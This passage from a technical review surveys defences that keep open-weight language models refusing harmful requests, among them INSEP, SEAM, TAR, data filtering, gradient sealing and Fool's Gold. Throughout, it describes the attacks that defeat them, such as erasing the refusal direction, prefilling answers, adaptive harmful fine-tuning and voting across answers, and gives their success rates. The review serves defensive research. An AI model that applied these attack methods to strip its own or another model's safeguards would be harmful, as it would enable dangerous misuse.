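ReFAT, DeepRefusal and ART instead simulate the edit during training. ReFAT and DeepRefusal remove an estimated refusal direction and train the model to refuse anyway. ART makes harmful answers less probable in the edited model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduced ART and tested it on Gemma 3 1B. After the refusal direction was removed, the model answered 49% of harmful requests if it had been trained with ART and 93% if it had not. ART also made the model refuse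 11% of harmless instructions, up from none.

Another approach, described in *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026), adds a strong false signal, or decoy, to the activations for harmful requests. An attacker who estimates the refusal direction then finds the decoy instead, and erasing it leaves refusal in place. In Llama 3 8B, attacks succeeded 85.1% of the time without a defence, 72.3% with random decoys, and 22.4% with decoys optimised to mislead the estimate, even without a term that stabilises training. All these versions scored within three points of the original model on MMLU. But Russinovich notes that attacks succeeded 65% of the time once the attacker adapted the estimate to the defended model.

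### How INSEP hides the refusal signal

*INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that such defences still leave harmful and harmless requests easy to tell apart along the refusal direction. An attacker can therefore estimate a new direction from the defended model. The paper's method, also called INSEP, is meant to remove the signal attackers use for this estimate.

Let r be the usual estimate of the refusal direction, the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless requests, scaled to length 1. Each request x then has a position p(x) = h(x) · r along it, where h(x) is the activation vector at the last token of the prompt. INSEP measures how far apart the two groups are with the ratio

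d = (mean_H[p] − mean_B[p])² / (Var_H[p] + Var_B[p]).

If the two averages are 2 apart and each group has a variance of 0.5, d is 4. Shrinking the gap to 0.2 lowers d to 0.04. Scaling all the activations down would not change d.

A model could easily make d small by losing the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but then it could not refuse selectively. The full training loss therefore has three more terms:

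L = λ_d · d(θ)/d(θ₀) + λ_r R + λ_c C + λ_p P.

θ₀ is the original weights, θ is the current weights, and the λs set the importance of each term. R penalises the model if its original refusals become less probable, and C does the same for its original answers to harmless requests. Both use only cases that the original model handled correctly, so training doesn't reinforce its mistakes. P trains the model to refuse even when the answer already begins with words of agreement.

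INSEP trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights frozen. At each step, it takes 128 requests of each kind and trains on the 64 of each that are easiest to separate. It also recalculates the direction every time, as an attacker could.

Before training, comparing positions along the refusal direction in Llama 3.2 1B identified the harmful request in a random pair of harmful and harmless requests 99.7% of the time. After training, it did so 48.8% of the time, about the same as guessing. But a different direction still distinguished harmful from harmless requests 99.9% of the time.

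Suppose, for example, that activations contain just two numbers. The first varies at random between −10 and 10, while the second is 0.1 for harmful requests and −0.1 for harmless ones. The second number separates the groups perfectly. But in samples of 300 requests each, the averages of the first number will typically differ by about 0.5 by chance, more than the 0.2 difference in the second. A direction estimated from the difference in averages will therefore point mostly along the first number, which is unrelated to harm.

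Brugere and colleagues suggest that the direction that still separates the requests tracks their content rather than the decision to refuse. When they erased it from the defended model, harmful answers scored only 0.036 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as after erasing the usual refusal direction (0.032). In the undefended model, the scores were 0.395 after erasing this direction and 0.540 after erasing the usual one.

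### Seven defences on eight models

Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six other defences on eight models with 1 to 14 billion weights. The six were ReFAT; ART; AMRA, which disguises refusal activations; and three more general defences, RR, LAT and Booster. They trained each defence three times on each model and tested it against five attacks, four that edited the weights and one that supplied the start of the model's answer.

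Because a broken model also gets a low harm score, the team measured coherence, refusals of harmless requests, MMLU accuracy and whether answers addressed the question. These are the main results for Qwen2.5 7B:

| Defence | Average harm over five attacks (0–1) | Harm from strongest attack | Coherent answers | Harmless requests refused | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.85 | 99% | 5% | 78.2% |
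| INSEP | 0.08 | 0.17 | 100% | 6% | 78.3% |
| ART | 0.35 | 0.60 | 98% | 6% | 77.7% |
| LAT | 0.35 | 0.86 | 87% | 8% | 77.5% |
| Booster | 0.38 | 0.77 | 99% | 5% | 73.5% |
| RR | 0.52 | 0.91 | 99% | 5% | 78.5% |
| ReFAT | 0.70 | 0.85 | 99% | 4% | 78.2% |
| AMRA | 0.06 | 0.12 | 54% | 33% | 66.3% |

AMRA has the lowest harm scores, but nearly half of its answers are incoherent. To penalise this kind of failure, the team combined the measures into one score:

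(1 − harm) × min(coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × min(1, MMLU / original MMLU).

Directness is the share of answers that address the question, and over-refusal is the share of harmless requests refused. Averaged over the eight models, INSEP scored 0.80, RR 0.56, ART 0.56 and the undefended models 0.47, and INSEP came first on every model. Counting only the strongest attack on each model, INSEP scored 0.74 and ART, the next best, 0.40, and INSEP came first on every model except Mistral 7B. INSEP's over-refusal was worst on Phi-4, which refused about 22% of harmless requests.

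INSEP's developers designed both the benchmark and the combined score, so the comparison probably favours their method. They checked for this in two ways. First, they left out the attack that supplies the opening of an answer, which INSEP is explicitly trained to resist, and the averages barely changed. Second, they searched for better settings for four of the rival defences on Qwen2.5 7B. The best rival then scored 0.76, still below INSEP's 0.86 with its default settings.

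Hiding the signal accounts for only part of the improvement. On Qwen2.5 7B, the combined score was 0.47 for the undefended model and 0.88 for the full method. When the team dropped the separability term and chose the training requests at random, the score was still 0.69, so about half of the gain came from the other terms, which are closer to ordinary refusal training.

### Why hiding refusal is not the same as coupling it

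INSEP changes what an attacker can learn from a model's activations, but it does not make general ability depend on refusal. Its loss rewards the model for keeping both, and no term penalises the model for remaining capable after it loses its refusals. An attacker who found a different edit could therefore still remove refusal with little loss of general ability.

The tests leave several such possibilities open. Attackers did not optimise new directions directly on the defended model, as Wollschläger and colleagues did on ordinary models. In Llama 3.2 1B, a somewhat broader search than the main tests allowed raised the worst harm score to 0.33. Extending INSEP's training to cover that search lowered the score to 0.13 but took more than three times as many training steps.

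The largest omission from Brugere and colleagues' main comparison is harmful fine-tuning, which they treat as a separate threat and test only in a small check on Llama 3.2 1B. After a short round of harmful training, the INSEP model's harm score was 0.717, and the undefended model's was 0.727. None of the seven defences changed the score by more than 0.07, and four made it worse, including Booster, which was designed to resist harmful fine-tuning. The team left fine-tuning out of the main comparison partly because the defences' results hardly differed. That is worrying for anyone releasing an open-weight model, because none of the defences helped much.

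### Making harmful training damage the model

If refusal were really tied to general ability, an attacker would have to choose between a model that refuses and one that no longer works. Henderson and colleagues proposed "self-destructing" models in 2023, and several teams have since adapted the idea to large language models. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) describes the most direct version, called SEAM.

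SEAM compares two gradients. One, g_h, belongs to the loss on harmful answers, and the other, g_b, to the loss on answers to harmless requests. A small training step of size η that makes harmful answers more probable changes the weights by −ηg_h. To a first approximation, it changes the loss on harmless answers by

−η g_h · g_b.

If the gradients point in similar directions, this number is negative and the model gets better at both harmful answers and other tasks. If they point in opposite directions, it is positive, so learning to give harmful answers makes the model worse at other tasks. SEAM therefore adds the cosine between g_h and g_b to its training loss and pushes it towards −1. Another term trains refusals, and a third makes harmful answers less probable, so that an attacker needs more training steps and the damage has more time to build up.

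In Wang, Zhu and Wang's tests on Llama 2 7B, SEAM slightly lowered average accuracy on four benchmarks before any attack, from 51.6% to 50.8%. The model stayed mostly safe after weak harmful training, and the strongest attack reduced its average accuracy to below 30%, close to guessing on some of the benchmarks. Without the gradient term, attacks barely affected general ability, so this term seems to cause the collapse.

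SEAM protected the model less completely when the harmful training covered categories of harm absent from SEAM's training data. Wang, Zhu and Wang count a model as compromised if its harmfulness score exceeds 10% while its average benchmark accuracy stays above 30%. After the mildest attack in this test, the model narrowly met that definition, with a harmfulness score of 11.7% and an accuracy of 49.7%. Stronger attacks reduced its harmfulness to almost nothing and also damaged its general ability.

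This kind of coupling has a more basic limit, because training sets the angle between the gradients only at the released weights and for particular examples, and further training can change it. Even at those weights, some small change will improve both harmful and harmless answers unless the gradients are exactly opposite. SEAM therefore makes one route to a harmful model harder but may leave easier ones open. Wang, Zhu and Wang report that SEAM also withstood some attacks that tried to preserve general ability, but they leave attacks designed specifically to bypass it for future work.

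Two related methods try to make harmful training damage a model's general ability. CTRAP simulates one step of harmful training and trains the model to answer ordinary conversation with a fixed error token after that step. SDD trains a model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text, in the hope that undoing this training will also damage its ability to follow instructions.

### Training against simulated attackers

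TAR (2024), short for Tampering Attack Resistance, also develops the work of Henderson and colleagues, but it aims to preserve refusal rather than destroy general ability. As Kuo and colleagues explain, each round of training simulates several steps of harmful fine-tuning. It then measures whether the attacked model still prefers refusals to harmful answers, and adjusts the original weights to improve the result. In simplified form, the loss is

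L(θ) = E[L_refuse(attack(θ))] + λ L_retain(θ),

where E is an average over the simulated attacks and L_retain penalises lost performance on harmless text. TAR therefore looks for starting weights from which harmful training makes little progress. Any guarantee extends only to attacks that resemble the simulated ones.

One response is to simulate stronger attacks, as *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) does with a method called PATCHER. In the paper's tests, PATCHER kept its advantage over other defences as harmful training continued, but the paper suggests that it still needs a wider variety of simulated attackers.

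### How the defences fared in independent tests

Early results for these defences were fragile. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Qi and colleagues (ICLR 2025) of TAR and RepNoise, which scrambles a model's activations for harmful answers. Changing the random seed, the training software, the prompt format or the fine-tuning data was enough to overturn conclusions from the original evaluations.

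Zloczower and colleagues then tested what happens when an attacker trains for longer. An attacker can decide how much training to do after the defender has chosen a defence and released the model. The researchers applied six defences to four models with 7 to 8 billion weights and trained each defended model on harmful answers at three levels of intensity. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. At the highest intensity, the defended versions of Llama 3.1 8B finished between 0.515 and 0.527, almost the same as the undefended version's 0.528.

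The six defences included CTRAP and SDD, which are meant to make a model degrade under harmful training, so the study also tests whether that happens. In one run with CTRAP on Zephyr 7B, harmfulness rose from 0.03 to 0.52, while average accuracy on four benchmarks fell from 57% to 50%, a loss an attacker would probably accept.

Another defence, VAA, did better in some cases, although its developers designed it to resist harmful training rather than to make the model collapse. On Qwen3 8B at the highest intensity, harmfulness ended at 0.24 and accuracy fell from 46% to 26%, about what guessing would give. On Zephyr, harmfulness never exceeded 0.07. But the defended Zephyr model started at only 43% accuracy, against 66% for the undefended one, so legitimate users would have a much less accurate model even without an attack.

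The study ran each combination only once, used one harmful dataset, and did not test SEAM or TAR. Russinovich cites an earlier version of the study, *One Step to the Side*, for the claim that adaptive fine-tuning defeats tamper-resistant defences as a class. The current version concludes only that these defences delay harmful training in most cases instead of preventing it.

Kuo and colleagues trained their own versions of SEAM and TAR on Llama 3.1 8B and tested them against a range of attacks, including some that involve no fine-tuning. The last two columns come from a second experiment with a separate set-up, but all the figures for harmful requests use the same benchmark.

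| Defence | MMLU before attack | Harmful requests answered: before attack | Refusal direction erased | Refusal direction erased (second experiment) | After harmful fine-tuning (second experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 13% | 85% | 99% | 77% |
| SEAM | 63.0% | 2% | 73% | 98% | 73% |
| TAR | 47.4% | 5% | 26% | 83% | 50% |

SEAM gave little protection against either attack. The team did not report general ability after fine-tuning, so the last column can't show whether the SEAM model degraded as intended. They also trained SEAM on different data from that used by its developers, which may have weakened it. TAR did better, but its result after the refusal direction was removed was 26% in one experiment and 83% in the other. This difference supports Qi and colleagues' warning about drawing conclusions from a single set-up.

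The first of the two columns for erasing the refusal direction also overstates what one attack achieves, because it counts a request as answered if any of 96 edited versions of the model answered it. With one version chosen in advance, the success rate was 58% for SEAM and only 6% for TAR, about the same as before the attack.

Adding ART to TAR in the second experiment helped somewhat. The model answered 67% of harmful requests after its refusal direction was removed and 43% after harmful fine-tuning. Both rates are lower than with TAR alone, but still far too high for a model whose safety depends on refusing.

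*TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) is a broader benchmark of attacks on trained safeguards. According to Russinovich, it shows that fine-tuning attacks are the most effective and that existing defences weaken when the attack varies. These results agree with the other independent tests, but none of them rules out a better defence in the future.

### Who pays for the protection?

A successful coupling would reduce a model's general ability when an attacker removes refusal, but barely affect it for ordinary users. TAR did nearly the opposite in tests by Kuo and colleagues. It lowered MMLU by more than 20 points before any attack, and erasing the refusal direction then raised MMLU slightly, from 47.4% to 48.4%. With SEAM, the same attack lowered MMLU by only 1.5 points.

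Zloczower and colleagues found an even clearer example in Llama 2 7B, which they protected with Vaccine, a defence that trains refusals to withstand disturbed activations. Harmful training then raised the model's harmfulness score from 0.01 to 0.39 and its average benchmark accuracy from 45% to 54%. Kuo and colleagues suggest that if a defence has damaged a model's internal representations, an attack that undoes the defence may repair some of the damage.

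Over-refusal is usually a smaller problem, but the result depends on the test. Kuo and colleagues found that SEAM raised refusals of ordinary instructions from 0.1% to 2.6% in Llama 3.1 8B. Wang, Zhu and Wang tested Llama 2 7B on harmless requests that sound dangerous and found that SEAM reduced refusals from 24% to 16%. TAR had its largest effect in a model with one billion weights, where it raised refusals of ordinary instructions from 0.5% to 5.4%.

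The harm to legitimate adaptation is harder to measure. Ponkshe and colleagues compared weight updates and found that useful training can resemble harmful training, so useful updates could also trigger a trap designed to react to harmful ones.

Wang, Zhu and Wang found little sign of this. After ordinary fine-tuning, their defended model matched the original at classifying film reviews and news, and scored 17.3% on school mathematics, compared with the original's 18.8%. Training it on 2,000 sensitive but harmless requests didn't trigger a collapse either. These results are encouraging but don't cover the most difficult legitimate uses. For example, a company building a filter for harmful content may need to train a model on many examples of the text the trap is designed to detect.

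## Is it safer to remove the harmful ability than to protect refusal?

If a model can't produce a usable harmful answer, an attacker gains little by removing its refusals. A developer could therefore try to remove the harmful ability instead of protecting refusal. Removal seems to work better the earlier it happens. A few harmful examples can largely restore an ability that pruning has disrupted, but teaching a model facts that its developer kept out of the pre-training data takes much more training. The main drawback is that removing dangerous knowledge can also weaken legitimate knowledge in neighbouring subjects.

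### The case for acting behind refusal

Orgad and colleagues argue that developers should make models safer by targeting the mechanism that produces harmful answers instead of strengthening refusal. They add that a model that can no longer write harmful material but still recognises it could moderate content or enforce a policy.

They offer this as a direction for research, not a finished defence, because pruning also affected answers to harmless questions about finance and they tested no model with more than 32 billion weights. A more basic problem is that anyone who downloads a pruned open-weight model can train it again.

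### Retraining a pruned model

Orgad and colleagues first retrained pruned and unpruned models on the harmless Dolly instructions, then sent them harmful requests without any further attack:

| Model | Harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning (0–1): unpruned | Pruned | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.300 | 0.036 | 88% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.204 | 0.083 | 59% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.224 | 0.153 | 32% |

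Pruning helped in all three models, but it helped the largest one least. The gap there was 0.07, and the pruned model's score had a standard deviation of 0.04 across three runs. Pruning also makes models refuse more, so some of the benefit may come from extra refusals that survived the fine-tuning.

The team then fine-tuned the models on 30 harmful examples, which largely restored the pruned models' harmful answers, but some of these answers had little usable content. When asked to develop a tool for generating fake reviews, the unpruned model listed the tool's features, while the pruned model gave a name and a one-sentence description. The usual classifier scored these answers 0.95 and 0.81, so it probably overstates how much ability returned. The team therefore had a second model rate how useful each answer would be to a malicious user, from 1 to 10. The median was 9 for all three unpruned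 models, and the pruned models gave more answers that scored between 1 and 4 than the unpruned models did.

Thirty examples can't contain the knowledge needed to answer a varied set of new requests, so most of that knowledge must have survived the pruning. Pruning had disrupted a route from the knowledge to an answer, and training on the thirty examples was enough to repair that route or build another.

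The empty answers are harder to interpret. The unpruned models had the same training and gave specific answers, so the examples alone can't explain the difference. Pruning may have destroyed some knowledge, or 30 examples may have been too few to fully restore the model's access to knowledge it still had. Training on more examples would help distinguish these explanations.

Developers can also try to delete harmful knowledge from a finished model, which researchers call unlearning. But *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) notes that current unlearning methods fail after a few steps of harmful fine-tuning, so much of the knowledge they seem to delete is evidently still there.

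### Never teaching the knowledge

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, kept dangerous knowledge out of their models by removing documents related to biological threats from the training data. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, or 8–9% of all documents. A milder version used a classifier in the last stage of training to keep harmless documents that the list had flagged.

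The team tested the result with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of facts related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in themselves. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times what defences added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text left the filtered models' scores unchanged but quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's activations for harmful material. The team saw no loss of ability outside biology.

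Still, 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the original training data. O'Brien and colleagues accept that this is not much, and that someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning could probably run thousands. They think the shortage of good training data may be the bigger obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

A filtered model can also use knowledge that someone puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no defence withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied passages. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right passage may not need the model much. This is less reassuring for a stronger model, which might combine many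 passages into a plan the user could not have made alone.

Filtering training data also doesn't work for every kind of harm. O'Brien and colleagues tested another team's models, whose training data had been filtered for toxic and other harmful text, and found that these models were not consistently harder to retrain than unfiltered ones. They suggest that models learn exact scientific facts from a small share of documents, whereas a tendency to be toxic or to go along with harmful requests needs no precise knowledge. Developers would therefore still need models to refuse requests such as writing hate speech.

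A model evidently needs much less knowledge to recognise a subject and refuse questions about it than to answer those questions. Rathi and Radford tested this with medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed medical words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents, and the resulting models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did.

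Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also used the removed documents as negative examples. They too chose medicine as the subject to suppress. After every 50 ordinary pre-training steps, one additional step made the removed medical text less probable. They then measured how much medical text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. In models with about one billion weights, this took 0.10 million tokens after filtering alone and 2.09 million after filtering with suppression, about 20 times as many. In their smallest model, suppression only tripled the number.

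Even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of that model's pre-training data. These results look much weaker than those of *Deep Ignorance*, where filtered models withstood 300 million tokens, probably in large part because the two studies measured recovery differently. A model can get better at predicting medical text by learning its vocabulary and style, but it needs particular facts to pass a multiple-choice test. How much retraining a filtered model withstands therefore depends heavily on what counts as recovery.

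### Making forbidden material harder to learn

Filtering comes too late for a model that has finished pre-training. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to make such a model slow to learn a chosen subject.

Their method relies on gates inside the MLP blocks. A gate with weights w receives the activations h, computes u = w · h, and passes u through a curve φ. During fine-tuning, the gradient for the gate's weights is

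c φ′(u) h,

where φ′(u) is the slope of the curve and c collects the effects of the rest of the network. When u is far below zero, the curve is almost flat and the slope is close to zero, so training hardly changes these weights. The method has three steps:

1. Train a throwaway copy of the model on a sample of the forbidden subject.
2. Find the gates whose values of u rise most.
3. Return to the original model and train it to keep u well below zero in those gates when it processes forbidden text. Other loss terms suppress forbidden answers and preserve ordinary ones.

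Li and colleagues tested this with facts about invented authors, which the models could not already know. The defender and the attacker had different facts about the same authors. In Llama 3.2 1B, an attacker who preserved at least 90% of the model's utility could reach a score of at most 50% without sealing and 28% with it. Sealing did not help in Qwen3.5 9B, where the score at a fixed point in the attack was 93% with sealing and 91% without. The score in that model fell to 45% when the defender had used exactly the facts that the attacker later taught, but a developer will rarely know the attacker's training data in advance.

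They also tried to remove hazardous knowledge from Zephyr 7B and keep it from returning. After a short attack, the model scored 34.1% on WMDP-Bio with sealing and 65.4% without any defence. An existing unlearning method kept the score to 34.8%, so sealing itself added little. The attack ran for only 150 steps, compared with 10,000 in *Deep Ignorance*.

"Sealing" also somewhat overstates what happened inside the model. In Qwen3.5 2B, the average slope in the chosen gates fell by about 23% on forbidden text the defender had not used. It also fell by 11% on text the method was meant to leave alone, which suggests the model uses these gates for both kinds of text. Even so, three defended models learned from harmless economics text nearly as well as undefended ones.

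### False answers behind refusal

In Fool's Gold, Russinovich instead leaves the knowledge in the model and assumes that attackers will remove refusal. The method trains a model to give fluent answers with a critical error once its refusals are gone. It simulates removing the refusal direction during training and trains the false answers only in that state. Other loss terms keep the unedited model refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones as before.

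A model can contain a behaviour that hardly ever appears until someone edits its weights. In a controlled experiment with a harmless marker phrase, the trained model wrote the phrase in 0.55% of its answers before refusal was removed and in 99.98% afterwards.

Seven of the eight models that Russinovich tested met the criteria for success. After an attack removed their refusals, 51–90% of their answers to hazardous requests contained a flaw that would make the procedure fail, 27–84 percentage points more than in undefended models after the same attack. But an attacker can compare many answers to the same request. Russinovich took the most common value for each critical detail across 64 answers and recovered a fully usable procedure for 8% of the requests tested on Qwen3 14B and 63% of those tested on Qwen3.5 27B.

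Russinovich also retrained Qwen3 14B after removing its refusals, which makes it possible to compare different training data:

| Qwen3 14B without refusals | Answers with a fatal flaw | Critical details stated correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 20% | 52–53% |
| Defended | 83% | 16% |
| Defended, after long retraining on harmless data | 42% | 16% |
| Defended, after retraining on another model's hazardous answers | 30% | 38% |
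| Defended, after retraining on false versions of those answers | 87% | 15% |

Retraining on harmless data halved the share of fatally flawed answers because it made the model's answers vaguer, but it added no correct details. Retraining on another model's hazardous answers did restore correct details, even though nobody had checked those answers individually. An undefended model also reached 38% after this training, so the result depended more on the information in the training answers than on knowledge the defence had failed to remove.

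The defence is therefore most useful when a model has information that attackers can't get from another model. Russinovich intends it for the first release of a new model or level of capability. It doesn't work against attackers who get past refusal with a prompt, because they leave the weights unchanged. False instructions can also be dangerous. An audit found a possible increase in hazard in 6.9% of the defended models' outputs, compared with 1.3% of naturally flawed answers from undefended models. And someone who modifies a model for a legitimate reason may get confidently worded errors without realising it.

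### What happens to legitimate knowledge?

All these methods require separating dangerous knowledge from legitimate knowledge. A vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack may both need to know how a virus spreads, so the two kinds of knowledge can come from the same training documents and depend on the same weights.

Glarou and Jaggi's results show how much removing one subject can harm a model's knowledge of a neighbouring one. They tried to remove medicine but keep biology, and measured the loss on the correct answers to test questions. The table gives the increase in loss compared with an unfiltered model, for models with about one billion weights. A larger increase means the model gives the correct answers a lower probability.

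| Method | Medicine | Biology | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 |
| Filtering words and phrases | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | +4.69 | +1.13 | +0.16 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during pre-training | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 |

Every method harmed performance on biology much more than on general subjects. With filtering alone, this could be because the removed documents also taught biology. Unlearning is better evidence of shared weights, because it started from the model trained on filtered documents and changed only its weights. It raised the loss on biology by a further 0.69, so biology and the removed subject probably share some weights or activations as well as documents.

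Suppression during pre-training separated medicine from biology better. In the largest model, it added 2.82 to the loss on medicine beyond filtering and only 0.15 to the loss on biology. In the smallest, with 113 million weights, it added 2.55 and 0.52. The overlap therefore seems to depend on model size and removal method, though even the largest of these models is tiny by current standards.

Rathi and Radford provide the best evidence that removing one ability can do little damage to others. When they filtered medical words and phrases out of the training data, their models with 1.8 billion weights scored around chance on two medical exams but showed no noticeable loss on multiple-choice tests of biology and other subjects. At the same level of medical ability, this also damaged biology less than filtering whole documents did. Part of the apparent overlap between medicine and biology therefore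 comes from filtering whole documents, which discards useful sentences along with the unwanted ones.

Unlike Rathi and Radford, Glarou and Jaggi found a clear loss in biology with the same kind of filtering. They measured how probable the correct answer was, which can fall without changing the option a model picks. Their models were also smaller, and the two teams set their filters differently. Rathi and Radford's result is good evidence that a model can remain useful in a neighbouring subject, but it does not show that filtering leaves that subject unaffected.

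The tests in *Deep Ignorance* leave a similar gap. O'Brien and colleagues excluded virology and medical genetics from their measure of legitimate biology because these subjects overlap too much with WMDP-Bio. That is reasonable for measuring general biology, but researchers would be most likely to notice a loss in these subjects. Fool's Gold also caused small losses of this kind. In its normal state, one defended model, gpt-oss-20b, gave wrong values for harmless laboratory procedures about five percentage points more often than before.

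Hacking ability may be harder to separate from general programming skill, because a programmer has to find and understand a flaw before fixing it. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, faced this problem with its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from training. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), adds that the company removed it from both the training texts and the reinforcement-learning exercises, and wanted to preserve general programming skill.

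On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3% of the tasks, the released model solved 81%, and a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5%. The cuts therefore prevented only about a sixth of the improvement. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. Knowledge from K3's pre-training may explain some of the remaining ability, but K3 already had that knowledge when it scored 33.3%. Much of the improvement probably came from better general programming and problem-solving, unless the filter missed a lot of relevant material.

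The released model scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, so it was still strong at coding. Measuring how much the cuts reduced its coding ability would require the score of the version trained without the cuts. The released model would also need to be retrained on the removed material, because losing 9.5 points of hacking ability offers little protection if a short round of fine-tuning restores it.
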